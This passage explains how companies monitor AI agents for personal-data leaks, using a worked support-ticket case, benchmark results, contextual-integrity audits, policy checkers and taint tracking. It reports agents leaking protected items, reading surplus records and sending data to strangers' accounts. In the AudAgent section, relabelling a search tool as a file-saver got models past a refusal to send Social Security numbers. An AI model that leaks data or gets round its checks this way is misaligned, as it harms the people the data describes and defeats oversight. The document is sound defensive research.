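The test finds nothing in the support agent's summary because the payment reference has only 12 characters, and a string needs at least 16 different characters to reach 4.0 bits. The request that carries the summary also contains the harness's login token, which a randomness test may well flag. The harness has to send that token to the ticketing service, so the company must exempt it in requests to that service.

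A random-looking string may also be harmless, such as the hash (fingerprint) of a file. Even a trained model has difficulty telling such strings from secrets. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's freely available model for detecting personal data and secrets on program code containing strings that resembled credentials. The model found 96.5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) that belonged to secrets (recall 0.965), but a quarter of the tokens it flagged did not belong to one (precision 0.75). Its typical false alarms included hashes, placeholders and sample credentials.

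### Identifying a person without a name

The last sentence of the summary can identify somebody even though it contains no name, number or address. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 50,000 customers have missed three payments, and one in 500 of those has told the company about an operation. Four people would then fit the description, and the surname in the first sentence may leave only one. A reader who already knew about the operation would recognise the customer and learn about her debts.

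The clues may be spread across several messages. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2026) describes how fragments that are harmless by themselves can add up to identify someone over a conversation, which a detector that examines each message separately cannot track. It proposes software that keeps a running record of the clues about each person. The support agent could create the same problem by writing three correct summaries on three tickets. Tool calls can also reveal more together than they do individually. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) uses synthetic profiles to test how much of a personal profile somebody could infer from recorded calls. It recommends limiting detailed arguments and results, keeping records for less time, and restricting links between records from different services.

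Ogundoyin and Ikram's results were more reassuring, but their test was narrower. They checked whether anyone could work out a specific protected value from messages that did not disclose it, either alone or in pairs, and confirmed no such case in 179,098 checks. Working out an account number from hints is much harder than recognising which customer a description fits, so the result does not show that the sentence about the operation is safe.

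### Classifiers built on language models

Language models can recognise personal data by its meaning, and detectors use them in three main ways.

Privacy Filter is a token classifier, which means it labels every token of a text in one pass. It assigns tokens to eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, account numbers, private web addresses, private dates and secrets. A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so that an address does not break into pieces. Privacy Filter would probably flag the name, the phone number and perhaps the payment reference in the support agent's summary. It has no category for health, so it is not designed to flag the operation. Changing its categories requires further training.

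GLiNER, a family of open models, takes the names of the categories as input along with the text. An operator could add "medical treatment" to the categories, and the model might then detect the word "operation". In the common versions, the model has to process the category names again with every text, which adds computation.

The most flexible method is to ask a general-purpose language model whether the text discloses anything private. A model used this way, often called a judge, can recognise that the last sentence describes one person's health and debts. If it also receives the billing records that the agent had read, it can identify that person as customer 2087. The company would have to run the judge on its own machines or accept another transfer of those records to a model provider.

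*AgentLeak* compares this method with simpler ones on 1,000 segments of agents' recorded messages:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Markers and patterns | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Language-model judge | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.93 |

El Yagoubi and colleagues chose a small model with 7 billion parameters as the judge because of its low cost. They set its threshold using only English text, and warn that other languages may need a different one. Ogundoyin and Ikram measured a similar precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.94 for a larger judge, on the cases that exact matching could not settle. Their sample contained only 32 leaks, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.98. They also chose the judge's threshold on the same sample, which tends to inflate the measured performance.

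Safeguards that rely on detection cannot protect personal data that the detector misses. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that removes protected values from messages to agents that should not receive them. It reduced the rate of such disclosures from 96.7% to 29.25%, and the detector had missed the protected value in 95.5% of the remaining cases.

### Accuracy by data type and language

A detector's accuracy on one type of data does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on short synthetic English texts, some with a clue before the value ("This is my home landline number:") and some with the value alone.

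| Data type | Precision, clue first | Recall, clue first | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Account number | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Name | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Phone number | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Private date | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Secret | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Address | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The support agent wrote "Phone:" before the number, which makes the number easy to find. When the clue came after the number, recall for phone numbers was 0.57. Across all data types, recall was 0.67 for text that spelled out digits as words and 0.63 for text with odd spacing.

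Personal data is harder to detect in longer texts. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested Privacy Filter on 32 existing datasets. On synthetic customer-support text, the closest match to the support agent's work, its precision was 0.46 and its recall 0.84 in English, and 0.54 and 0.81 in Spanish. F1 for the English text was 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for addresses. Uppala counted a detection as correct only if it matched the exact start and end of an item, so flagging "Ms Okafor" instead of "Okafor" could count as an error. The overall F1 for the English text was 0.60, still well above Presidio's 0.43 and the 0.42 of GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. GPT-4o did better on synthetic medical questions, with an F1 of 0.70 against Privacy Filter's 0.46.

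The next table gives Privacy Filter's scores for selected languages, taken from the model card. The English and Dutch scores come from an established synthetic dataset, and the others come from texts that OpenAI generated in a similar format.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Dutch | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 0.90 | 0.86 |
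| Hausa | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Uppala's results for other scripts look far worse, with an F1 of 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian. Those tests covered only names, in a general dataset not designed for personal data. Privacy Filter was trained to flag private people and leave public figures alone, so a test full of public names probably understates its accuracy on customer messages. The gap is still large enough that a company with Ukrainian customers should run its own test.

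Hsu and Berlin of Cisco compared their own small detector with three others under stricter conditions. For each type of data, they set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most one in 1,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on synthetic text in eight languages. A dash means they could not make a fair comparison.

| | Hsu and Berlin's detector | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
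|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, email address | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Recall, phone number | 0.904 | 0.808 | 0.935 | 0.948 |
| Recall, card number | 0.976 | 0.685 | 0.568 | – |
| Recall, tax number | 0.854 | 0.637 | 0.395 | – |
| Median delay per text | 20 ms | 77 ms | 27 ms | 174 ms |
| Peak graphics memory | 0.3 GiB | 11.0 GiB | 5.8 GiB | 6.3 GiB |

Even the slowest of these adds little to a model's response time of a second or more. If the support agent's requests were about as long as the test conversations, Privacy Filter would need about half an hour of computing a day to check all 10,000. General-purpose models need much more. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that checking an agent's full record of messages and tool calls can take a lot of computing, so it compares only lightweight detectors.

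The Cisco detector's recall for card, Social Security and tax numbers together was 0.99 in German and 1.00 in English, but 0.65 in both Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's detector scored between 0.41 and 0.88 across the eight languages.

These scores depend heavily on who decided what counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the test text using their own definitions. Their detector's recall for Social Security numbers was 0.923 under the new labels but 0.237 under the dataset's original labels, for the same output. Many of the original labels covered numbers that nothing in the text identified. For example, the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was labelled as containing a passport number. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed labels for five types of identifier and agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. A buyer can therefore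 compare vendors' scores only if they are based on the same labels as well as the same text.

Detectors rank differently on information about health, religion or crime. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive types of data, which include medical information and dates of birth, Presidio's recall was 0.07, while the general-purpose language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.74 and 0.77. Presidio found 2% of partial forms, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, and the two models found 78% and 84%. Vats and colleagues caution that their generated text may state sensitive facts more plainly than real text does. A phrase such as "allergy to penicillin" is easier to recognise than a remark about missed payments after an operation.

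A company can improve on all these figures by training a detector on its own text. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on 100 labelled examples of French customer-support text. The model reached an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for Privacy Filter without extra training. The training and test examples came from the same synthetic dataset, which makes the task easier than it would be with real tickets. Even so, labelling a few hundred tickets takes little work.

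### Text in images

A detector that reads only text finds nothing in a screenshot, so text scanners could not have caught the PixelLeak images. To check an image, the DLP tool first has to run text recognition, which locates the lines of text and converts them to characters for the other detectors to scan. If the support agent attached a screenshot of the billing page instead of typing a summary, this step might recover the phone number and payment record.

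Recognition errors weaken the later checks. If the software reads a zero as the letter O, neither a pattern nor a fingerprint will match. It may also separate a value from its label when a page has several columns. Privacy Filter's results show how much a missing label can affect the detection of phone numbers.

Screenshots tend to contain far more information than the task requires. *ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) describes images from agents that operate a computer's screen as full of names, email addresses, customer identifiers and access keys. A tool that flagged every screenshot containing personal data might flag nearly all of them. Photographs of people and handwritten notes can also identify someone, but ordinary text recognition may recover nothing useful from them.

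### Planted marker records

A company can add invented customers to its billing database, each with a unique name, phone number and payment reference that serve as markers. No real ticket concerns these customers, so their details should never appear in a summary or on a public website. The DLP tool searches outgoing text for the markers, which takes very little computing power. A match is almost certainly a real problem, and the markers in *AgentLeak* caused no false alarms.

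Markers reveal only leaks that include one. They would not expose the mistake on ticket 58213, because customer 2087 is a real person. Suppose one in 1,000 of the company's records is a marker. An agent that leaks a single random record has a 0.1% chance of including one. If it leaks 1,000 random records, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Markers are therefore much better at exposing bulk exports than leaks of single records.

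The company can improve these odds by designing markers around a known weakness in the agent. The support agent confused two customers because it searched by surname, so the company could give its invented customers the most common surnames in the database. A search for one of those names would return a marker along with the real customers, and the agent might copy the marker's details into a summary. Monitoring would still miss the marker if the agent paraphrased the record and left out its unique values.

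## Deciding whether a transfer was permitted

Support staff need the customer's name and recent payments to answer a question about a double charge, so the support agent has to send some personal data to the ticketing service on almost every ticket. Finding a phone number in the agent's summary therefore does not show that anything went wrong. If the company counted each detection as a breach, it would record close to 2,000 a day.

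To decide whether the transfer on ticket 58213 was permitted, an investigator needs five facts:

- The data: a phone number, a payment, and a remark about debts and an operation.
- The person it describes: customer 2087.
- The recipient: the ticketing service, and everyone who can read the ticket.
- The purpose: answering customer 1041's question about a double payment.
- The authority: a standing rule that lets the agent comment on the current ticket.

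Content detectors can identify the data and sometimes the person it is about. The proxy's record shows the recipient, and the ticket shows the purpose. It is harder to determine whether the transfer was authorized, because the standing rule permits comments without specifying whose details they may contain.

### Contextual integrity

Most research on this question starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting where the information was shared, such as a clinic or a bank. These norms cover who may pass on what to whom. *Capable but Careless* (2026) points out that sending sensitive text is not a violation in itself.

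*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent or confidentiality. A flow is appropriate only if all five parameters fit the norms of the setting. The table compares a correct summary with the one on ticket 58213.

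| Parameter | Correct summary | Other customer's details on ticket 58213 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The company, through its agent | The same |
| Recipient | The ticketing service and support staff | The same |
| Data subject | Customer 1041 | Customer 2087 |
| Information type | The two payments on 3 March | Phone number, last payment, debts, operation |
| Transmission principle | The customer asked for help with this bill | None, since customer 2087 asked for nothing |

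A transfer can also violate contextual integrity when it concerns the right customer. Suppose customer 2087 told the company about her operation to explain her missed payments. If she later asks about a change of address and the agent mentions the operation on her ticket, it has moved the information out of the setting in which she shared it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an assistant uses a health detail from an advice session in an email to a colleague. It adds that the legal idea of "purpose" covers only part of this, because contextual integrity also depends on the people involved and the conditions of sharing.

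According to *Privacy Conductor*, some researchers have derived norms for data flows from legislation and written them as logical formulas, while others have surveyed people about which flows they find appropriate. A company with one support agent can write its own norms, such as "the agent may post payment details on that customer's own ticket if they help to answer the question". Norms are harder to write for general-purpose assistants. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single instruction can lead such an agent to act on several services, so nobody may be able to identify the relevant settings in advance. Researchers disagree about whether the theory needs revising or only a new way of applying it.

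A norm for the support agent has to cover more than the wording of its summary. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes three common ways an agent's information flow can go wrong. The agent can give more detail than the task requires, send information to too wide an audience (such as a group thread), or leave out a fact but include enough context for the recipient to work it out.

### Audits of contextual privacy

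In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) tested whether agents follow such norms in conversation. They gave an agent a task and a person's profile, with each item marked as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose for that task. In an insurance claim, for example, the agent might be allowed to share current diagnoses but not a hereditary cancer risk. A second language model talked to the agent and tried to learn a protected item. A third model counted a leak if the agent stated the item, or if the conversation revealed enough for the second model to guess it correctly and consistently.

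Agents leaked the protected item in up to 75% of conversations. The monitoring model raised no false alarms and missed almost no leaks, but it had access to the protected item's true value. A company reviewing real tickets would first have to decide which of thousands of items were protected on each ticket.

A language model can also judge a flow before it happens. In *Judging Before Propagation* (2026), a judge receives the five parameters, the recipient's task, the applicable norms and a history of what the recipient has already received. It can refuse an item that looks harmless but would be revealing when combined with earlier ones. However, it cannot treat past disclosures as permission for a new one. This rule is also sensible for people reviewing alerts, since the agents in the PixelLeak case had uploaded screenshots so often that the uploads looked like normal practice.

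Tests of this judgement differ in what they measure. *AgentCIScope* (2026) notes that one benchmark based on regulations, privacy policies and court cases mainly tests whether a model can recognise a violation, which does not show whether an agent avoids violations while working. A test also has to reward necessary disclosures, because otherwise an agent that sent nothing would get a perfect score. *Capable but Careless* does this by listing both what the agent must share and what it must withhold.

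### Destination allowlists

An allowlist specifies which destinations an agent may contact, and all others are refused. Enforcing it requires checking only the recipient, so it takes little compute and is easy to explain.

A domain name identifies the company that runs a service, but not the account that receives the data. Code hosts, form builders and model providers give accounts to almost anyone. *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* (Willison, 2026) collects several cases in which agents sent data to strangers' accounts on allowlisted services. Allowlists can also go out of date. One still included a domain whose registration had expired, so a stranger could register it and receive the data.

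A company can reduce this risk by approving accounts as well as domains. An inspecting proxy can read the login in each request and reject any login the company did not issue. The proxy may also have to check the destination within the service, as the PixelLeak uploads showed.

None of this would stop the transfer on ticket 58213. The agent used the company's login to post on the right ticket at an approved service, so the transfer would pass every check on its destination.

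### Turning privacy policies into rules: AudAgent

A written policy covers more than destinations, but software cannot check an agent's actions against ordinary prose. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, present a tool that converts a privacy policy into rules with five parts: the type of data, how the company collects it, the purpose, the third parties that may receive it, and how long the company may keep it. The tool works in four steps:

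1. Four language models read the policy separately and extract its rules. AudAgent keeps the data categories that at least three of them found.
2. While the agent works, AudAgent reads the traffic between the harness, the model and the tools. Presidio marks the personal data in it.
3. AudAgent notes whether each item came directly from the user, whether the task uses it, which tool receives it, and how much time has passed since the agent collected it.
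4. A small state machine for each type of data compares these notes with the policy. An item may move from collected to used to disclosed only if it meets the condition for each move. AudAgent reports a violation if an item gets stuck or if no rule covers its type.

It also stores a hierarchy of terms, so that a rule about "contact information" applies to an email address.

Zheng and colleagues justify the vote with a formula. If M models each judge an item correctly with probability α, and m of them find it in the policy, the probability that it belongs there is

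P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α)^(2m − M))

With four models, three votes and α = 0.8, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.25²), or about 0.94. It assumes that the models make independent mistakes, which Zheng and colleagues call idealised because models may share training data. Voting can also discard a correct answer. The three-vote threshold removed a category for temporary chats in the retention section of OpenAI's policy because only DeepSeek's model detected it.

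In a demonstration of AudAgent, a user asked an agent to search for a friend called Bob and complete his contact details. Anthropic's policy permitted the agent to process Bob's data, but the user had added a rule against sending personal email addresses to outside tools. AudAgent flagged the search because it contained Bob's email address. Monitoring added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to the task, plus a one-time start-up delay of under four seconds.

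Zheng and colleagues tested how accurately AudAgent detected data types, but not how often its final verdicts were right. On 100 prompts that they labelled by hand, it had a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.80. On 100 samples with labels from an existing dataset, its F1 score was 0.57.

For the support agent, the rules are a bigger problem than detection. AudAgent reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant", and counts data as relevant if it appears again later in the task. Customer 2087's phone number appears again in the summary, so AudAgent would count it as relevant. The rules also have no field for whose data it is. If the policy allows phone numbers to go to the ticketing service, it allows any customer's number to go on any ticket.

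A policy may also omit a sensitive type of data. None of the four AI providers' policies in the study had specific protections for US Social Security numbers. All four providers' models refused to put such a number into a web search. When the search tool was described as a file-saving tool, Claude and Gemini used it without a warning, DeepSeek asked for confirmation, and GPT-4o refused. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave AudAgent a built-in rule that blocks the collection and disclosure of these numbers.

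### Comparing the data sent with the data needed: AgentRaft

Another test is to compare what the agent sent with what the task needed. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, define over-exposed data as

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the agent retrieved, D_trans is what it sent, D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is what the receiving tool needs to function. The backslash means "without". In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor, and the agent also includes the card number and security code.

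On ticket 58213, D_total is the two billing records and D_trans is the summary. D_int is the information about the double payment, and D_nec might include the ticket holder's name. Removing D_int and D_nec from the summary leaves the phone number and the last payment, which both came from the lookup. This test catches the error that an allowlist and AudAgent's rules would miss. The remark about missed payments is harder to classify because no single field in the record contains it.

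AgentRaft tests agents before companies use them. It maps which tools can pass data to which others, then writes requests that lead the agent along each path from a tool that reads data to one that sends it out. Each request covers only some of the available fields. AgentRaft marks the other fields and checks whether they reach the receiving tool. It then uses votes from three language models to decide whether that tool needed them, based on principles from European, Californian and Chinese privacy law.

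Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public directory to find the most common uses, but they did not test all of them. They built four agents with 121 functions in total, ran them on GPT-5.1 and filled them with invented data.

| Unit | Tested | With over-exposed data |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of tools | 608 | 347 (57%) |
| User requests, about five per sequence | 3,035 | 1,158 (38%) |
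| Data fields sent in those 1,158 requests | 2,756 | 1,803 (65%) |

The 65% covers only requests in which something had gone wrong, so it overstates the share of surplus data in all transfers. The other two figures suggest that the problem is concentrated in certain sequences. If 38% of requests had failed at random, about 91% of sequences would have failed at least once in five attempts. A company could therefore reduce the problem by fixing the worst combinations of tools.

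The team determined the correct answers by checking 100 requests by hand for each agent. Against these answers, the voting models reached 97% precision and 98% recall. All of these requests involved over-exposure, so the check does not measure how often the vote would wrongly flag an agent that had sent only what it should.

The benefit of voting is also hard to reconcile with the published counts. For one agent, the three models working alone wrongly flagged 32, 38 and 42 of about 94 necessary fields, or 112 false alarms in total. At least nine fields must therefore have received two or more false alarms, so a majority vote on the same answers would have produced at least nine false alarms. Lin and colleagues report only four. The models must have given different answers when they voted, perhaps because their instructions were different, so voting alone cannot explain the improvement.

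### Checking what an agent reads: PrivacyPeek

On ticket 58213, customer 2087's record had already gone to the model provider before the agent wrote its summary. An agent can therefore cause an unintended transfer by reading more data than the task requires, even if its summary is correct.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents read more than they need. Its benchmark has 1,182 invented cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and customer support. In one case, an agent needs two laboratory results and can request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which includes a national identity number and a home address. In other cases, the agent could also open unrelated files, records from the wrong period or documents marked confidential. The agent can complete every task without reading anything extra, and no case involves an attacker.

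The team decided on the correct answers before testing any model. For each task, they listed the minimum data the agent needed to finish correctly. Software then compared the tool results with a list of items outside that minimum. The table shows five of the ten models tested. A dash means the team did not test the privacy instruction on that model.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with surplus data read | With a privacy instruction |
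|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 7% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 36% |

Models that completed more tasks also tended to read more surplus data, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten models. This may be partly because weak agents make fewer successful calls of any kind. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and read surplus data less than half as often, so a capable agent doesn't have to read so much of it. None of the ten is a leading model today, and the rates for current models could be quite different.

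All five models that were instructed to respect privacy still did more than half as much surplus reading as they did without the instruction. Confidentiality warnings were even less reliable. After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the tools and asked the agent a question about a sensitive item. For five models, the disclosure rate was at least three percentage points higher in cases with a warning inside the data than in the other cases. Restricting what the tools return is likely to work better than asking the agent to be careful.

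This test would flag the support agent if the billing tool accepts customer numbers, because the agent should have used one instead of a surname. It would not flag the agent if the tool can search only by surname, because the agent could not have avoided the second record. In that case, the company needs to change the tool.

### Provenance labels

The checks so far depend on recognising data in the text after the agent has handled it. A provenance label, also called taint, is a mark that follows data from its source, so that its origin is known when it leaves. The labels that AgentLoupe uses to trace system events identify the exchange behind a connection, whereas these identify the data. For the support agent, they could work as follows:

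1. The billing tool labels each record it returns with the customer's number and the permitted recipients. One record gets "customer 1041, own tickets only" and the other "customer 2087, own tickets only".
2. When software copies or combines labelled values, the result takes the labels of everything that went into it.
3. The posting tool looks up who holds ticket 58213 and compares that customer with the labels on the summary.
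4. The label for customer 2087 does not match, so the tool blocks the post or raises an alert.
5. If the company has a good reason to release the data anyway, an authorised person or program removes the label and logs the decision. Security researchers call this declassification.

The check does not depend on the form of the data. A label on the phone number would remain if the agent spelled out the digits or translated the text.

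### Labels on phones: TaintDroid

Researchers developed this method for ordinary software long before language models used tools. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert et al., 2014) describes a modified version of Android that labelled data from sources such as the location sensor, the address book and the microphone. Each variable could carry up to 32 different labels. The labels spread as apps copied values, exchanged messages and wrote files. When labelled data reached the network, TaintDroid logged the label, the app and the destination.

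In 2010 the team used it to examine 30 popular apps that could use the phone's location, camera or microphone. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising servers, and seven collected the device's identifier, in some cases with the phone number. Two-thirds of the apps used sensitive data suspiciously, and the share was similar when the team repeated the study in 2012 with the 20 apps that still existed. Tracking slowed a demanding processor test by up to 32% but had little noticeable effect on ordinary use.

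TaintDroid had two weaknesses that matter for agents. It followed data that a program copied but missed implicit flows, in which data affects a decision. For example, a program can check whether a secret digit is 7 and, if so, write a new 7 elsewhere, which reveals the secret but carries no label. TaintDroid also kept only one set of labels per file, so one sensitive value marked the whole file as sensitive. *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016) reports that this caused many false positives.

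### Labels and language models

A language model makes both weaknesses worse. It processes the whole conversation at once, and any part may influence any word of its reply. No instruction in the program copies the phone number from the billing record to the summary, so a tracker like TaintDroid has no copy operation to trace inside the model.

The cautious solution is to give the model's output every label in its input. *SPA* (2026) does this, and permits a tool call only if each argument meets the tool's policy. This prevents a model from removing a label by rewriting text. But once the billing lookup has returned two customers, even a perfect summary of the double payment carries both customers' labels, and the posting tool's policy would block it. The same happens on every ticket where the agent reads data it doesn't need.

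One way around this is to separate the agent's planning from the data it reads. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes CaMeL, a system that does this and restricts how outside data can affect the agent's actions. The support agent could similarly plan the lookup and the post before seeing any records. Ordinary software could then pick out the ticket holder's record and give only that record to the model that writes the summary. This suits a routine task better than an open-ended investigation, where the agent cannot know the next step until it has read the previous result.

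Another option is to keep labels on the original records and use a separate model to check whether the outgoing text reveals them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called FlowSeal. Each sensitive record has a label naming its owner, based on the data's source rather than the agent's opinion of its sensitivity. Software outside the agent's conversation intercepts every call that writes or shares data and checks the destination. If protected data might leave, a separate language model compares the records with the proposed text. This model does not receive the agent's conversation, so nobody can use that conversation to argue for an exception.

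In tests with people or agents trying to obtain protected records, FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0 and 3.3% of items. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Shim and colleagues assumed the tools were trustworthy and did not test prompt injection. For the support agent, the separate model would receive customer 2087's record and the summary. It might recognise the remark about the operation, but if it didn't, the label would not prevent the leak.

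*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that reconstructs labels after the event from the agent's full log. It builds a graph of where data entered, where the agent stored it and where it might have left. It saves labels alongside the agent's stored notes, so it can connect a document from Monday to a report from Thursday. For each outgoing call, it looks for planted markers, shared wording and similar meaning, comparing long documents piece by piece. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. This check can reveal implicit flows, but it relies on another model's prediction, which could be wrong.

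The team tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which were designed to carry data from a source to an outgoing call. It achieved an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for Fides, an earlier system that relies on labels and known paths between tools. The correct answers were based on each scenario's design, so a scenario built to carry data counted as a case where data had travelled even if the agent ignored the planted text. The scenarios also concerned an attacker's content influencing an agent, so the scores may not apply to customer records leaving a company.

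NeuroTaint shows where data went, and the user decides whether the flow was harmful. FlowSeal's labels identify a record's owner, but somebody still has to decide who may receive the record.

### Who decides what was intended

These systems differ in who decides whether a transfer was permitted. AgentRaft takes the user's request as the statement of intent and uses language models to judge what else was necessary. AudAgent applies the AI provider's policy and any rules the user adds. FlowSeal can request consent from a record's owner. Zhang and colleagues argue that the person responsible for the workflow should set the agent's limits with a data steward, a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field, rather than letting the agent set its own.

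The choice matters when people disagree about what the agent should send. Suppose customer 1041 asks on the ticket for a full payment history, but company policy allows only the last payment. AgentRaft's definition would treat the full history as intended, while a check against company policy would report a violation. Both results are correct, because a transfer can be intended without being permitted, as when an employee has an agent email the client list to a friend.

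Zhang and colleagues' answer is the most practical for a company monitoring its own agent, because the company controls the data and can write its limits before any transfer. A user can narrow those limits, for example by asking the agent to leave out a phone number, but should not be able to widen them. Otherwise, anyone who could write to the support agent could authorise a disclosure.

The data subject has the least say in whether a transfer is permitted. Customer 2087 took no part in the conversation and did not write the policy. Even customer 1041 may object to an outside ticketing service receiving payment details, although company policy allows it. Such expectations matter under contextual integrity, but an action log does not record them. They can affect the verdict only if the company considers them when writing its rules, asks for consent, or has a legal duty to respect an objection.

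The company also has to decide how to handle transfers its rules don't cover. The standing rule on ticket 58213 allowed comments on the current ticket and did not mention other customers. An automated check might treat that omission as permission. Zhang and colleagues recommend sending ambiguous items to a person, who in this case would probably reject the transfer within seconds. The company could then add the condition that a comment may contain only the ticket holder's details, and software could check this on the next ticket.

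## Turning signals into alerts

As a fixed rule, a comment may contain only the ticket holder's details, so a post that breaks it should trigger an alert. Most signals are weaker evidence. A phone number in a summary, a lookup that returns two customers, or a connection to an unfamiliar address usually has an innocent explanation. The company has to choose which signals, alone or in combination, are worth having a person review.

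### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever an event meets a set condition. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, publishes several such rules for AI tools. *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* raises an alert when an AI tool connects to a domain whose ending malware often uses. *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* raises one when an AI tool opens stored credentials or browser data.

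A rule can also compare an event with past records. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* raises an alert when an AI tool on a Mac contacts a domain that hasn't appeared in them before. The rule covers only a list of named programs, which doesn't include curl, a common command-line tool that agents use to send files. To reduce the number of alerts, Elastic exempts about a hundred address patterns, including GitHub, Amazon's cloud and the analytics company Mixpanel. It still labels the rule's noise as medium and expects false alarms when vendors change their servers or developers try out new integrations.

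The rule suits the support agent better, because that agent contacts only two outside services. The company could alert on any other destination, with no exemptions. But the company still has to check the content of ordinary requests, nearly all of which are harmless, to catch mistakes like the one on ticket 58213.

### How many alerts would be real

Suppose that five of the support agent's 10,000 daily requests contain data that should not leave. The company's monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags one harmless request in 100. On an average day:

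- Real alerts = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95
- Share of alerts that are real = 4.75 ÷ 104.7 = 4.5%

The monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmless requests and 95% of bad ones, but more than 19 in 20 of its alerts are false. There are 1,999 harmless requests for every bad one, so a 1% error rate on harmless requests produces about 20 false alerts for every bad request. The next table shows the effect of lowering the false-alarm rate, assuming a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert.

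| False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Share real | Reviewing time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 | 4.5% | 17.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 15 | 32% | 2.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 6 | 83% | 1 hour |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the company needs more than two full-time reviewers, who work nearly four hours for each bad request they find. Cutting the rate to 0.1% saves 15 hours a day, and one person can do the remaining work in a morning. Improving recall helps much less, because even a monitor that caught every bad request would find only one more every four days.

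*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows that when break-ins to a computer network are rare, even a very low error rate can produce many false alarms relative to real ones. Its example is a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by two intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, about a third of its alarms would be false if it wrongly flagged just one in 100,000 harmless records. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention. The inputs were rough assumptions, but the conclusion holds wherever bad events are this rare.

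Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also a misleading measure when malicious sessions are rare. *ANT* tested 13 ways of recognising malicious agent sessions from encrypted traffic. Of the 209 test sessions, 189 were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alert would have been 90.4% accurate. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but seven of them found fewer than half of the malicious sessions.

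The support agent's reviewers can reduce their work by grouping related alerts and correcting repeated mistakes. The second customer's record was in three of the day's requests, which the monitor can group into one case for the ticket. False alarms tend to share causes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that they mostly come from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as engineers responding to an emergency. *LogNEO* (2026), which describes a detector for conventional server logs, reports that 62% of 50 inspected false alarms were rare but valid operations. If the support agent's monitor keeps mistaking one kind of order number for a card number, a single correction can remove dozens of alerts a day. But a broad exemption also hides real transfers. Elastic's exemption for GitHub, for example, would have hidden the PixelLeak uploads.

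### Sequences and totals

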